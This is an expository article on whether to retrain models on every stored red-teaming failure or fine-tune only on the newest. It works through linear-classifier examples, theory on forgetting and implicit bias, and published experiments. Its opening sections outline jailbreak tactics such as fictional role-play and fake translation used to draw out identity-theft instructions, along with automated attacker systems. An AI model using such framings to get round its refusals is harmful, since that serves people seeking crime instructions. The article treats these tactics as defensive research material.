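# Retraining on all collected failures versus fine-tuning on the newest ones

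## Collected failures and the two ways to train on them

An input that a trained machine-learning model currently gets wrong is called a counterexample or a failure, and developers often turn these inputs into new training data. Once they have gathered several batches of failures, they can train on them in two basic ways. In full retraining, they start from an early state of the model or from scratch and train on every failure collected so far, usually together with the ordinary training data. In an incremental patch, they train the current model a little further on only the newest failures. Many practical schemes fall between the two and use replay, which adds some or all of the old failures to the data for an update.

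### The cycle

Suppose a chat model refuses to give step-by-step instructions for stealing someone's identity. A user then asks for a novel scene in which an old thief teaches an apprentice the trade, and the model writes out the instructions as dialogue. Fictional role-play is a familiar way around a model's refusals, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of an automated attacker, lists it alongside rewording and indirection. The developer pairs the prompt with a response the model should have given, such as a refusal or a scene without workable instructions, and adds the pair to the failure store, which holds all failures found up to the current round. The developer then trains the model, tests it and searches again for inputs that make it fail. This deliberate search is called red-teaming.

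In the second round, the red-teamers find that the model also gives the instructions when asked to translate them from an invented foreign manual. The store now holds two failures, and the developer has to decide whether to train on both or only on the translation prompt. If training only on the translation prompt makes the model fail on the novel-scene prompt again, this is called forgetting, the return of an earlier failure after training on later ones.

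Re-running the old prompts would catch that relapse but would not replace a search for new failures. The model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every prompt, so a change that fixes one answer can worsen its answers to prompts that nobody has stored. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which describes a safety-trained language model, gives this as a reason to collect new attacks against each version, so that the new set includes weaknesses that earlier updates introduced.

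*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large automated version of the cycle. Three attack programs generate prompts against the current model, and a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5. Only prompts that draw a 5, meaning complete compliance with a forbidden request, enter the training pool. The system then trains several candidate updates and compares them on requests kept out of training. The next round attacks the best candidate that also remains useful on harmless tasks.

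### Data and starting weights

Retraining a model involves choosing which data to train on and which weights to start from, and developers can make these choices separately. The data can be all the collected failures, only the newest, or the newest with a sample of the old. Training can start from random weights, a fixed checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights, for instance from before any safety training), or the weights from the previous round, which is called a warm start. A developer who writes "we retrained on all the failures" has specified the data but not the starting weights.

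| Failures in the data | Start from random weights | Start from a fixed checkpoint | Start from the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Full retraining | Full retraining | Warm start with full replay |
| Newest and a sample of the old | New model, partial record of failures | Same checkpoint each round, partial record | Patch with partial replay |
| Newest only | New model, no earlier fixes | Earlier fixes lost unless the checkpoint has them | Incremental patch |

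The usual comparison leaves out the top right cell, where a developer trains the last model on the whole store of failures. This run uses the same data as full retraining and the same starting weights as a patch. If it turns out better than a patch, the improvement comes from the old data, since the starting weights were the same. Comparing full retraining with a patch can't show whether the data or the starting weights mattered, because both differ. Training on only the newest failures, as in the bottom row, makes little sense unless it starts from the last model, because only that model's weights carry what it learned in earlier rounds.

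*MART*, a method for language models, belongs in the patch cell, although its target model trains on few corrected failures. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use one model to write attacks against a target model, and in each round they train the latest target only on that round's prompts and responses. The prompts that succeed as attacks mostly go to train the attacker, and the target learns chiefly from its own answers that already scored well for safety and helpfulness.

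Zheng and colleagues explicitly set the mixture in each training recipe as three shares that add up to one: examples built from current failures, replayed examples from earlier safety training, and general tasks such as mathematics or instruction following. The default is (1, 0, 0), which uses only current failures, and the initial trials start from the current model. This is an incremental patch, except that in the first round every candidate also trains on successful attacks from the original safety data. General tasks are added later, at a starting share of 15% or 20%, if a candidate has become worse at following instructions.

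Replay can also be selective. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, one language model plays both attacker and defender under reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high score. The worry behind the design is that a steady supply of new attacks could make the model forget hard cases it has met before. Prompts that the defender handles badly therefore go into a pool, and training draws on the pool again according to a priority score:

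(1 − r) + c·√(ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the defender's latest reward on the prompt, from 0 for a complete safety failure to 1 for a proper refusal, n is the number of times training has replayed the prompt, N is the number of prompts in the pool, and c sets how much weight neglected prompts get. The system gives priority to prompts with low rewards and prompts it has rarely replayed. When a prompt's reward reaches a threshold, the system deletes it from the pool. This keeps the pool small and hard, but unlike a failure store, the pool doesn't retain repaired prompts. If a later update undoes a repair, the replay rule doesn't bring the deleted prompt back, and the relapse shows only if the attacker happens to write a similar prompt again.

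### Where the method comes from

The cycle is older than chat models. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a technique for writing programs automatically, a learner proposes a program and a verifier looks for an input on which the program violates its specification. The learner uses any such input to propose another program, and the process is certain to end if the set of possible programs is finite. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, trace the technique to work in which a human writes a partial program, or "sketch", and the machine fills in the rest. They also distinguish learners that can store every counterexample from learners with fixed memory, a division close to the one between training on the whole store and patching. The formal learner in their earlier paper, *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), computes each new program from the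 previous program and the latest examples, much like patching.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, applied the idea to neural networks that detect cars. Their system renders road scenes and adds those the network gets wrong to the training set. The network then trains on the enlarged set, and the process can repeat. They mention a related method from computer vision, hard negative mining, which adds chosen negative examples to reduce false alarms. Another line of work began with "build it, break it, fix it", a 2016 approach to secure programming. Language researchers adopted the build and break steps in 2017. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, repeated all three steps in a loop, with paid participants trying to fool a detector of offensive messages.

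In program synthesis, the learner normally returns a program that handles every stored example correctly, and a verifier may be able to prove the final program correct. The same approach gives less assurance with neural networks, because training only moves a numerical score in the right direction. A developer has to check afterwards whether the network still fails on the stored examples.

### Consistency and loss

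A hypothesis is one candidate rule from inputs to outputs. For a neural network, each setting of the weights gives one. A hypothesis is consistent with the failure store if it gives the right answer on every counterexample there, and the set of all consistent hypotheses is the version space, a term that *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a chapter of an online AI textbook, defines in the same way. In symbols, for a set of hypotheses H and a store D of inputs x with right answers y:

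V(H, D) = { h in H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in D }

A new counterexample can remove hypotheses from this set and can never add any.

A toy problem from Jha and Seshia's 2014 paper shows how examples shrink the set of consistent candidates. The candidates are rectangles on a grid of whole numbers, and the target is the rectangle with corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Suppose the learner has the origin as an example inside the target, and the verifier has returned four counterexamples outside it: (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Each side of the rectangle can then be at distance 0 or 1 from the origin, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 consistent rectangles. Adding (1, 1) as an inside point cuts them to four, and adding (−1, −1) leaves only the target. A learner that stopped after the four counterexamples would fit every failure so far but could still pick any of 15 wrong rectangles.

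Full retraining looks for a model in the version space of the whole store, meaning one that fits every collected failure. A patch is trained to fit only the newest batch, so the patched model stays consistent with the older failures only if training happens not to change its answers to them. The version space can be empty. If one annotator stores a refusal as the only right answer to the novel scene and another stores a harmless scene for the same prompt, no model that gives one answer per prompt can satisfy both.

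Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the data, rather than searching the version space directly. The usual loss for a two-label classifier is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's score for an example, counted as positive when it favours the right label. The loss is about 0.69 at u = 0, where the model is undecided, about 0.007 at u = 5 and about 0.00005 at u = 10, but it never reaches zero.

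Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. If some weights label every training example correctly, doubling them doubles every u, which lowers the loss on every example without changing any label. No finite weights therefore minimize the loss, a result also stated in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. They show that gradient descent, the standard method of taking small steps that reduce the loss, drives the loss towards zero while the weights grow without limit.

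When people write that a model reached "zero loss", they usually mean that it makes no errors on the training data. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) distinguishes the two, starting the "terminal phase" at zero error and continuing training towards zero loss. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) defines the same phase as beginning when "the training loss is zero", which for this kind of loss can only be shorthand.

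A low average loss does not prove consistency, meaning that the model labels every stored failure correctly. If a store holds 1,000 failures and the average logistic loss is 0.01, the total loss is 10. Each wrong label adds at least 0.69, so the model could still mislabel as many as 14 of the failures. Conversely, a model with u = 0.1 on every example makes no errors, but its average loss is 0.64. The loss guarantees that every label is right only when its total over the whole store is below 0.69, so counting the errors is simpler.

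### Fitting a failure in a language model

A classifier fits a failure when it gives the stored input the correct label. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each with some probability, so the same prompt can produce different responses. For a language model, what counts as fitting a failure therefore depends on the kind of training.

With demonstrations, the store holds each prompt with a response to imitate. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the stored response. A lower loss therefore means that the response has become more probable, but it may still be improbable, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a refusal has 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, every token looks well learned, yet the model produces the whole refusal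 word for word only about once in 200 tries. The other 199 responses may be refusals in slightly different words, or some may be the thief's lesson, and the loss on the stored refusal does not show which.

Checking a language model's consistency with a stored failure thus takes more than comparing its output with the stored text. Someone has to sample responses and judge them, and the result depends on the number of samples and the judge's threshold. *ReSI* counts an attack as successful only if the judge gives the response a 5, so a response that scores 4, because it contains explicitly prohibited content but does not fully comply, counts as a defence. Before reinforcement learning, Zheng and colleagues also sample eight responses to each prompt by default and keep the prompts on which only some responses earn the reward, which means the model fails on those prompts on some tries but not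 others. Reinforcement learning can work without a stored answer. Wallace and colleagues note that demonstrations have to be fully labelled, whereas reinforcement learning takes the malicious prompt and rewards safe behaviour. Each stored entry is then a prompt with a way of grading responses.

Preference training needs the most care. Here the store holds a prompt x with two responses, a preferred one y⁺ and a dispreferred one y⁻. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, and its relatives lower a loss that depends on the difference

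ln π(y⁺ | x) − ln π(y⁻ | x)

where π is the probability that the model assigns. The loss falls as the gap widens, and it fixes neither probability. Say the refusal starts at 0.20 and the harmful answer at 0.10. After training they stand at 0.02 and 0.0001. The refusal was twice as probable as the harmful answer and is now 200 times as probable, so the loss has dropped a long way. But the refusal has become ten times rarer, and all other responses together have gone from 70% to 98%. Some of those may be harmful answers in other words.

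Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that this happens in practice. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, an open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The preferred response tends to lose more probability when the model's internal representations of the two responses are similar. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the damage and worked better than adding a demonstration-style term to the loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, change the loss to keep the preferred response's probability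 up, but find that this narrows the gap between the preferred and rejected responses.

For the novel scene, a low preference loss means that the model ranks the stored refusal above the one harmful scene stored with it. To find out whether the model now refuses, the developer still has to send it the prompt, preferably many times, and read the responses.

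## Choosing the data: all failures, only the newest, or a sample

A model with only two weights is enough to show how training on the newest failure can bring back an earlier one.

### How a patch undoes an earlier fix

A linear classifier with weights w labels an input x as +1 if w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative, where w·x is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of w and x. Let z be a failure's input multiplied by its correct label. The classifier is right on that failure when w·z is positive, and requiring w·z ≥ 1 leaves some room for error. In this model, a patch moves w to the nearest point where w·z ≥ 1 for the newest failure, regardless of the effect on older ones.

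Start at w = (0, 0) with a first failure z₁ = (1, 0). The nearest point that fits it is (1, 0). The second failure is z₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). This could be the input (0.8, −0.6) with the label −1, which resembles the first input but needs the opposite answer, much as a harmless request can resemble a harmful one. The current score on z₂ is −0.8, which is 1.8 too low. Since z₂ has length 1, the shortest repair is to add 1.8 times z₂:

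(1, 0) + 1.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.44, 1.08)

The second failure now scores exactly 1, but the first scores −0.44 and is wrong again.

The patch changed the first failure's score by 1.8 × (z₁·z₂) = −1.44. In a linear model, a patch for one failure can lower another's score only if z₁·z₂ is negative, and the drop is larger the worse the model did on the new failure. Developers can't check this as easily in a large neural network, because the effect of one example on another changes as the weights change.

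Training on both failures together gives w = (1, 3), the smallest weights that satisfy both requirements. Patching can also get there if the developer keeps returning to both failures:

| Patch on | w afterwards | Score on first failure | Score on second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.8 |
| Second | (−0.44, 1.08) | −0.44 | 1 |
| First | (1, 1.08) | 1 | −0.15 |
| Second | (0.08, 1.77) | 0.08 | 1 |
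| First | (1, 1.77) | 1 | 0.26 |
| Second | (0.41, 2.21) | 0.41 | 1 |

From the fourth patch on, both labels are right, although one score is always below 1. Each patch after the first multiplies the weights' distance from (1, 3) by 0.8, so each pass through both failures multiplies it by 0.64. Even the patch that broke the first fix reduced this distance, from 3 to 2.4.

### Many patches in a row

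Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, prove general versions of these observations. Their learner receives batches of examples one after another. In each round it minimizes the exponential loss on the newest batch, which is the sum of e^(−w·z) over its examples, plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights:

(λ/2) · ‖w − w_previous‖²

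They assume that the learner trains to convergence in every round and that the penalty is weak (λ approaches zero). The weights then grow very large, but their direction, which alone decides the labels, approaches the direction found by moving in each round to the nearest point that fits the newest batch. They call this procedure sequential max-margin training. With one example per batch, it is the Passive-Aggressive algorithm, an older online method, and it is the procedure in the table above.

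Their results on forgetting also assume joint separability, meaning that some weights fit every batch at once. Under that assumption, no patch takes the weights further from the set that fits every batch. This is because the weights that fit a single batch form a convex set, one with no dents, which contains all the weights that fit every batch. A patch moves the weights to the nearest point of that convex set, which never increases their distance to any point inside it.

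However, the weights may stay far from the joint set no matter how many batches the learner sees, as Evron and colleagues show with a sequence of single-example batches spread around a circle in three dimensions. They measure forgetting by the squared shortfall from a score of 1 on the worst old example, which was 1.44² ≈ 2.07 after the second patch above. In their construction, forgetting comes close to the theoretical maximum, ‖w*‖²R², where w* is the smallest-norm set of weights that fits every example and R is the length of the longest example. Each patch still succeeds on its own batch, so a developer who tested only the newest failures would miss the forgetting.

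If batches come back, the learner does converge to weights that fit them all, though possibly to different ones from those that joint training would choose. For two batches in alternation, the squared distance to the joint set after k patches is at most

‖w*‖² · exp(−k / (4‖w*‖²R²))

In the example, ‖w*‖² is 10 and R is 1, so the formula guarantees only a 5% reduction per pass, while the squared distance falls by 59%. With T batches, the number of patches needed to reach a given accuracy grows at most as fast as T² if the batches recur in a fixed cycle, and at most as fast as T if each patch picks a batch at random. These bounds support occasionally replaying old failures at random over never returning to them, but they are upper bounds, so they don't prove that random order is faster.

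The guarantee also depends on the penalty. If λ shrinks fast enough from round to round, for instance by squaring each time, the learner may not reach the joint set even with just two recurring batches. A more sophisticated penalty can't always replace the old data either. Some methods for continual learning use Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the outputs depend on each weight, to discourage changes to the weights that mattered earlier. Evron and colleagues show that one such penalty prevents forgetting entirely in linear regression, but give a two-dimensional classification problem in which it does not.

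Real training departs from these assumptions because language models aren't linear and developers usually stop before convergence. Stopping early makes no difference if each batch holds one example and training always stops at the same low loss, but with several examples per batch it can lead to different weights. Joint separability is also a strong assumption for failures that several people have labelled over several years.

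### Four kinds of attack on image classifiers

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, compared the choices of data on neural networks. They used adversarial training, in which an attack program alters each training image to make the network fail, and the network then trains on the altered images. They started with a network trained against one type of attack and introduced three more, one at a time. The ℓ₂ attack limits the overall size of the change, StAdv bends the image, ℓ∞ limits the change to any single pixel value, and Recolor shifts the colours.

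Their main measure is union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every attack. If four attacks each fooled the network on a different tenth of the images, accuracy would be 90% against each attack but union accuracy would be 60%. This is the right measure when an attacker can choose which attack to use.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training on only the newest attack repeatedly erased earlier gains. Accuracy against StAdv was 54.5% just after training on it, but fell to 11.17% after training on ℓ∞ alone and to 3.93% after training on Recolor alone. Union accuracy over all four attacks ended at 2.49%. Average accuracy over the four attacks was still 42.26%, and accuracy on unaltered images was 90.41%, so neither figure would have revealed the problem. Training on each new attack for 25 passes through the data instead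 of 10 lowered the final union accuracy to 1.92%.

Sampled replay, which uses one known attack for each small batch of images and chooses attacks with a high recent loss more often, reached 29.44%. Fine-tuning on the most damaging known attack for each image reached 36.02%, and the best network trained from scratch in the same way reached 37.44%. Fine-tuning therefore achieved nearly all of the gain over newest-only training, which means that most of the gain comes from including the old attacks rather than from retraining from scratch.

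Training from scratch on all the attacks was not enough by itself. When Dai and colleagues minimized the average loss over the four attacks, the network reached only 30.39%, and picking an attack at random for each batch gave 30.76%. Both are close to the result of sampled replay during fine-tuning. Even when every failure is stored, how much each one counts depends on the training objective, and an average lets good results on easy attacks offset bad results on hard ones.

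The last update took 3.1 hours for newest-only training, 2.3 for sampled replay and 8.5 for worst-attack fine-tuning. Dropping the old attacks saved no time compared with sampling them, since both methods compute one attack per batch and some of the older attacks are quicker to compute than Recolor. Including the initial training and earlier updates, the three methods took about 16, 16 and 27 hours. The best run from scratch, which trained once with all four attacks known, took 61 hours according to the main comparison and 55.5 according to the appendix. Repeating worst-attack training from scratch each time a new attack appeared would have taken about 167 hours, based on the appendix's figures.

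The ranking of fine-tuning and training from scratch was not the same everywhere. Dai and colleagues also started from ℓ∞ instead of ℓ₂, and ran both sequences on ImageNette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The table gives union accuracy after the fourth attack, in percent, with 10 passes through the data for each fine-tuning update:

| Images and first attack | Newest only | Sampled replay | Worst known attack | Best from scratch |
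|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 2.49 | 29.44 | 36.02 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 15.78 | 37.23 | 41.48 | 37.44 |
| ImageNette, ℓ₂ | 22.55 | 36.31 | 41.40 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.29 | 50.55 | 54.19 | 55.31 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ₂ | 1.42 | 10.57 | 14.55 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 9.92 | 15.83 | 18.61 | 19.15 |

Training from scratch did best on ImageNette and CIFAR-100 in both orders, by almost 14 points in one case and about half a point in another. On CIFAR-10, worst-attack fine-tuning did best in the second order. The harm from dropping old attacks also varied widely. On ImageNette with ℓ∞ first, newest-only training came within 0.3 points of sampled replay. As in the two-weight model, some sequences of failures conflict strongly and others hardly at all.

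The paper's main proposal is a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's output scores. In theory, the gap in loss between two attacks can't be much larger than the combined distance by which they move those scores, so making the network less sensitive to one attack should help against the other. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ₂ attacks first, using the penalty in both the initial training and the updates raised the result from 2.49% to 19.2% for newest-only training and from 29.44% to 34.92% for sampled replay. It also doubled initial training time, from about 8.7 to 17.2 hours. The penalty helped sampled replay on ImageNette, but with the same attack order on CIFAR-100 it lowered the result from 10.57% to 8.11%. In the main experiment, the penalty reduced forgetting, but replaying old attacks helped more.

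In these experiments, the developer stores attack programs, which generate new altered images against the current weights throughout training. Old jailbreak prompts in a failure store are fixed texts, so a model can learn to refuse them and still fail on a rewording that an attack program would have searched for. The results for replay are therefore probably better than they would be with a fixed list of the same size. The closest equivalent for a language model is to keep the red-teaming programs and run them again in each round.

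### Keeping every failure in text

Two earlier experiments with human attackers kept all their data from round to round. Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds of attacks on an offensive-message detector and collected 1,000 new messages that fooled it in each round. They trained each new version on the messages from all rounds so far and on the original data, a set of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The paid attackers could score up to 5 points by fooling the current detector, and their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

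The third detector mostly kept the earlier fixes. The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are really offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that are flagged). From the second detector to the third, F1 fell from 79.0 to 78.2 on test messages from the first round and from 64.4 to 62.1 on those from the second.

However, the detector got worse on ordinary comments. On the original Wikipedia test, F1 fell from 83.3 for the first model to 78.0 after three rounds. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, meaning that about 29% of the comments it flagged were harmless, up from about 15%. The training data included the original comments throughout, but this did not fully protect performance on ordinary comments. When the attackers could write replies within a conversation, their average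 score against the third detector rose back to 2.89, because they could suggest something offensive without saying it outright.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected data over twenty rounds. The model had to decide whether a paragraph implies a given sentence, and the researchers used only ten paragraphs so that it could improve quickly. In each round, paid writers wrote 550 sentences while trying to fool the current model, and the researchers then fine-tuned that model on everything collected so far. For comparison, other writers wrote the same number of sentences with no model to fool, or while trying to fool a model that never changed.

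For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences gave the most accurate models on a separate test written by experts. After twenty rounds, the sentences written against the updated model led to 26% fewer errors than the ordinary ones. They were also more varied and more complex, which may explain both the slow start and the later advantage. Even after about 700 training examples on each paragraph, the best model reached only 84.4% accuracy, against 93.2% for people. On two established tests with other texts, all the trained models did about as well as the model they had started from, so the gains on these ten paragraphs did not measurably carry over to others.

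Both experiments show that training on all collected failures can work over several rounds. Neither included a model trained on only the newest round, so they can't show how much worse such a model would have done.

### How much old data to replay

Recent tests on language models have looked at how much safety data a developer needs to mix into other training. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B, an open model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. A separate model rated the harm in the answers to dangerous prompts from 0 to 4. With randomly chosen safety examples, the average changed as follows:

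| Safety examples added | Share of all training data | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 |

The first 250 examples lowered the score by 1.42 points, and the next 750 lowered it by only 0.38. Larger amounts also led the model to refuse more harmless requests. The choice of examples mattered most when there were few of them. With 150 examples, using only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the categories of harm, lowered the score to 1.19, compared with 1.48 for a random choice. With 1,000 examples, the difference was 0.04. A small sample should therefore be chosen to cover many kinds of failure, which a large random sample will usually do already.

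In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested replay over several updates. They trained two open chat models on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. In each update they mixed 500 safety examples with 5,000 task examples, so about 9% of the data was replay. They did not try other amounts.

Without replay, the share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B complied with rose from 52.1% to 69.6%, averaged over three task orders. With replay, it fell to 1.0%, but the model's refusals of harmless requests chosen to look harmful rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Performance on the three tasks hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only attacks and task scores would have missed the increase in refusals. Llama-3-8B initially complied with 5.8% of harmful requests. Its compliance rate rose to 38.3% without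 replay. With replay, it fell to 1.2%, while refusals on a milder test of harmless requests rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

The training objective used on replayed prompts matters too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also replayed the same 500 prompts while training the model to match the original model's output scores instead of the supplied answers. On Mistral, this gave 46.7% compliance with harmful requests and 18.1% refusal of harmless ones, both near the starting values. Matching the old model preserves its behaviour, including its faults, so this objective suits a developer who wants to protect a good model during unrelated training. It can't repair the failures in a failure store, because the old model already had them.

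The mix of prompts in the replayed data may matter as much as its size. The main set contained 70% harmful prompts and 30% harmless ones. In two task orders, the researchers also tried an even split on Mistral, using both objectives together. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. Two runs on one model don't establish the best ratio, but the direction of these changes makes sense. A store of successful jailbreaks contains mostly prompts the model should refuse, so a developer who replays it should add similar but harmless requests.

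Replay also displaces new examples if the total amount of data is fixed. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes updates of 256 examples in which 59, about 23%, were replayed examples that replaced new ones. Replay generated from a list of the model's existing tasks held average forgetting on separate test questions to 3.5%, against 5.0% for random replay. But the gain on the new task was also smaller, at 0.49 percentage points instead of 0.98. Adding replay on top of the new data keeps all the new examples but takes more training time.

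Developers can also replay data from outside the failure store. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open model, Nemotron 3 Super, on new data mixed with part of its original training data and with answers that the unmodified model generated. This protects general abilities such as following instructions. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying data from a model's first stage of training greatly reduces forgetting, but that limited model capacity keeps forgetting from falling below a certain level. A small model may therefore forget something with every fix, however much old data the developer replays.

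### What speaks for each choice

Training on every stored failure is easiest to justify when attackers can try every known method and a single relapse is serious. The developer doesn't have to guess which old failures would return after training on the new ones. But the stored labels have to be correct, and failures are harder to label than ordinary examples because they tend to lie near the border between right and wrong. Wallace and colleagues had at least three other people label each of their 11,000 adversarial sentences and kept only the 6,911 with strong agreement. They discarded 37% of the adversarial sentences, compared with 30% of those written without a model to fool.

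No classifier can fit contradictory labels, but they affect the two methods differently. If the store holds the same input with both labels, patching the two entries in turn would move the input's score from 1 to −1 and back for as long as the developer continued. Training on both together with the logistic loss settles at a score of 0, where the classifier is undecided. Neither result is useful, but with joint training the loss on those two entries stays high, so a developer can find them.

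Out-of-date labels are harder to notice, since each was right when someone wrote it. Suppose a company used to refuse questions about medicine doses and now wants its model to answer them. For one such question, the store has 30 old entries labelled with a refusal and 10 new ones labelled with an answer. If these are the only two possible responses, the cross-entropy loss over all 40 entries is lowest when the model answers with probability 10/40, or 25%. Full retraining would therefore mostly bring back the old policy, while fine-tuning on only the 10 new entries would push the model towards the new one. Full retraining could do the same if the developer first corrected or deleted the 30 old entries, but that is possible only if the store records which policy each label followed.

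Some labels are wrong from the start. Pham and colleagues drew on safety data that its makers had labelled as safe, but found that it included refusals of harmless requests, such as one to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky. Full replay would train the model on that mistake in every round.

Fine-tuning on only the newest failures suits an urgent repair, a change of policy, or a case where the developer no longer has the old data. It is a reasonable risk if the new failures have little to do with the old ones, as seems to have been the case in one of the ImageNette sequences. The developer can't know this beforehand and has to test the fine-tuned model on the old failures to find out.

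Sampled replay makes sense when the store has grown too large to use in every update. Each update then takes a fixed amount of compute, but protects less well against each old failure as the store grows. If each round replays a random tenth of the store, a given failure has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never appearing in ten rounds. Sampling more often from the kinds of failure that the current model handles worst, as in the image experiments, makes better use of the same number of examples. This requires the developer to keep testing the model on the whole store, including the failures left out of training.

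## Why models that fit every collected failure can still differ

A patched model and a fully retrained model can both answer every stored failure correctly and still give opposite answers to a prompt outside the store. A linear classifier with two weights is enough to show this.

### Two classifiers that fit the same failures

Take the failures (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both with the correct label +1, which could stand for "refuse". As before, a patch moves the weights to the nearest point where the newest failure scores at least 1. From (0, 0), the first patch gives (1, 0). The second failure then scores 0.6, which is 0.4 too low, so the second patch adds 0.4 times that failure:

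(1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 0.32)

The second patch causes no forgetting this time. The two inputs point in similar directions, so the patch raises the first failure's score from 1 to 1.24. If we instead train on both failures together, the smallest weights that give each a score of at least 1 are (1, 0.5).

| | Patched in order | Smallest weights that fit both |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1.24, 0.32) | (1, 0.5) |
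| Score on (1, 0) | 1.24 | 1 |
| Score on (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the weights | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Margin | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Score on the unseen input (−0.4, 1) | −0.176 | 0.1 |

The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, which equals the lowest score divided by the length of the weights. The jointly trained classifier has the larger margin and refuses the unseen input, while the patched one answers it. The store has no label for this input, so it can't be used to determine which classifier is right. Refusing is correct if the request is harmful, but it is an over-refusal if the request only resembles a harmful one.

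These are only two of the many classifiers that fit. Any weight direction between −37° and 90° from the first axis labels both failures correctly. About 54% of that range labels the unseen input +1, and the rest labels it −1. The two failures determine the label only for inputs whose directions lie between theirs, or directly opposite that range, which is about 30% of all input directions. The patched and jointly trained classifiers are 12° apart, so they disagree on about 7% of input directions. That may not matter much for ordinary users, but an attacker can look for inputs where the two disagree.

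### Which solution gradient descent finds

Scaling up either set of weights drives the logistic loss towards zero, but gradient descent still heads towards one of the two. A tendency of a training method to reach one fitting solution rather than another, though the loss does not ask for it, is called implicit bias. Soudry and colleagues prove that when some weights fit every example, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

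w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term keeps growing, so the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ, the maximum-margin direction. In the example, ŵ points in the direction of (1, 0.5).

This happens because each example's contribution to a weight update is scaled by 1/(1 + e^u), where u is its score. A score of 5 gives a scaling factor about 150 times as large as a score of 10. As all the scores rise, nearly all of the update comes from the examples with the lowest scores, called support vectors, and the weights approach a weighted sum of them. In the two-failure example, both failures are support vectors, and ŵ is 0.625 times their sum.

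The classifier approaches the maximum margin very slowly. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the gap to the maximum margin shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Going from a million steps to a trillion makes the loss about a million times smaller but only halves the gap. A developer who stops soon after the last training error disappears may therefore have a classifier that is still far from the maximum margin. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization*, also show that the final direction can be a poor predictor of how the model behaves during training. They construct a run, starting from an already trained classifier, in which the loss on a separate evaluation example is close to zero at the beginning and end but large in between.

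Other training methods have other biases. Adam, a common choice for training neural networks, divides each weight's step by an estimate of its gradient's size plus a small constant ε. When the gradients are much larger than ε, all weights move by about the same amount. For a single failure at (2, 1), gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (2, 1), and Adam moves them in roughly the direction (1, 1). Both directions fit the failure, but on the input (2, −3) they give scores of 1 and −1.

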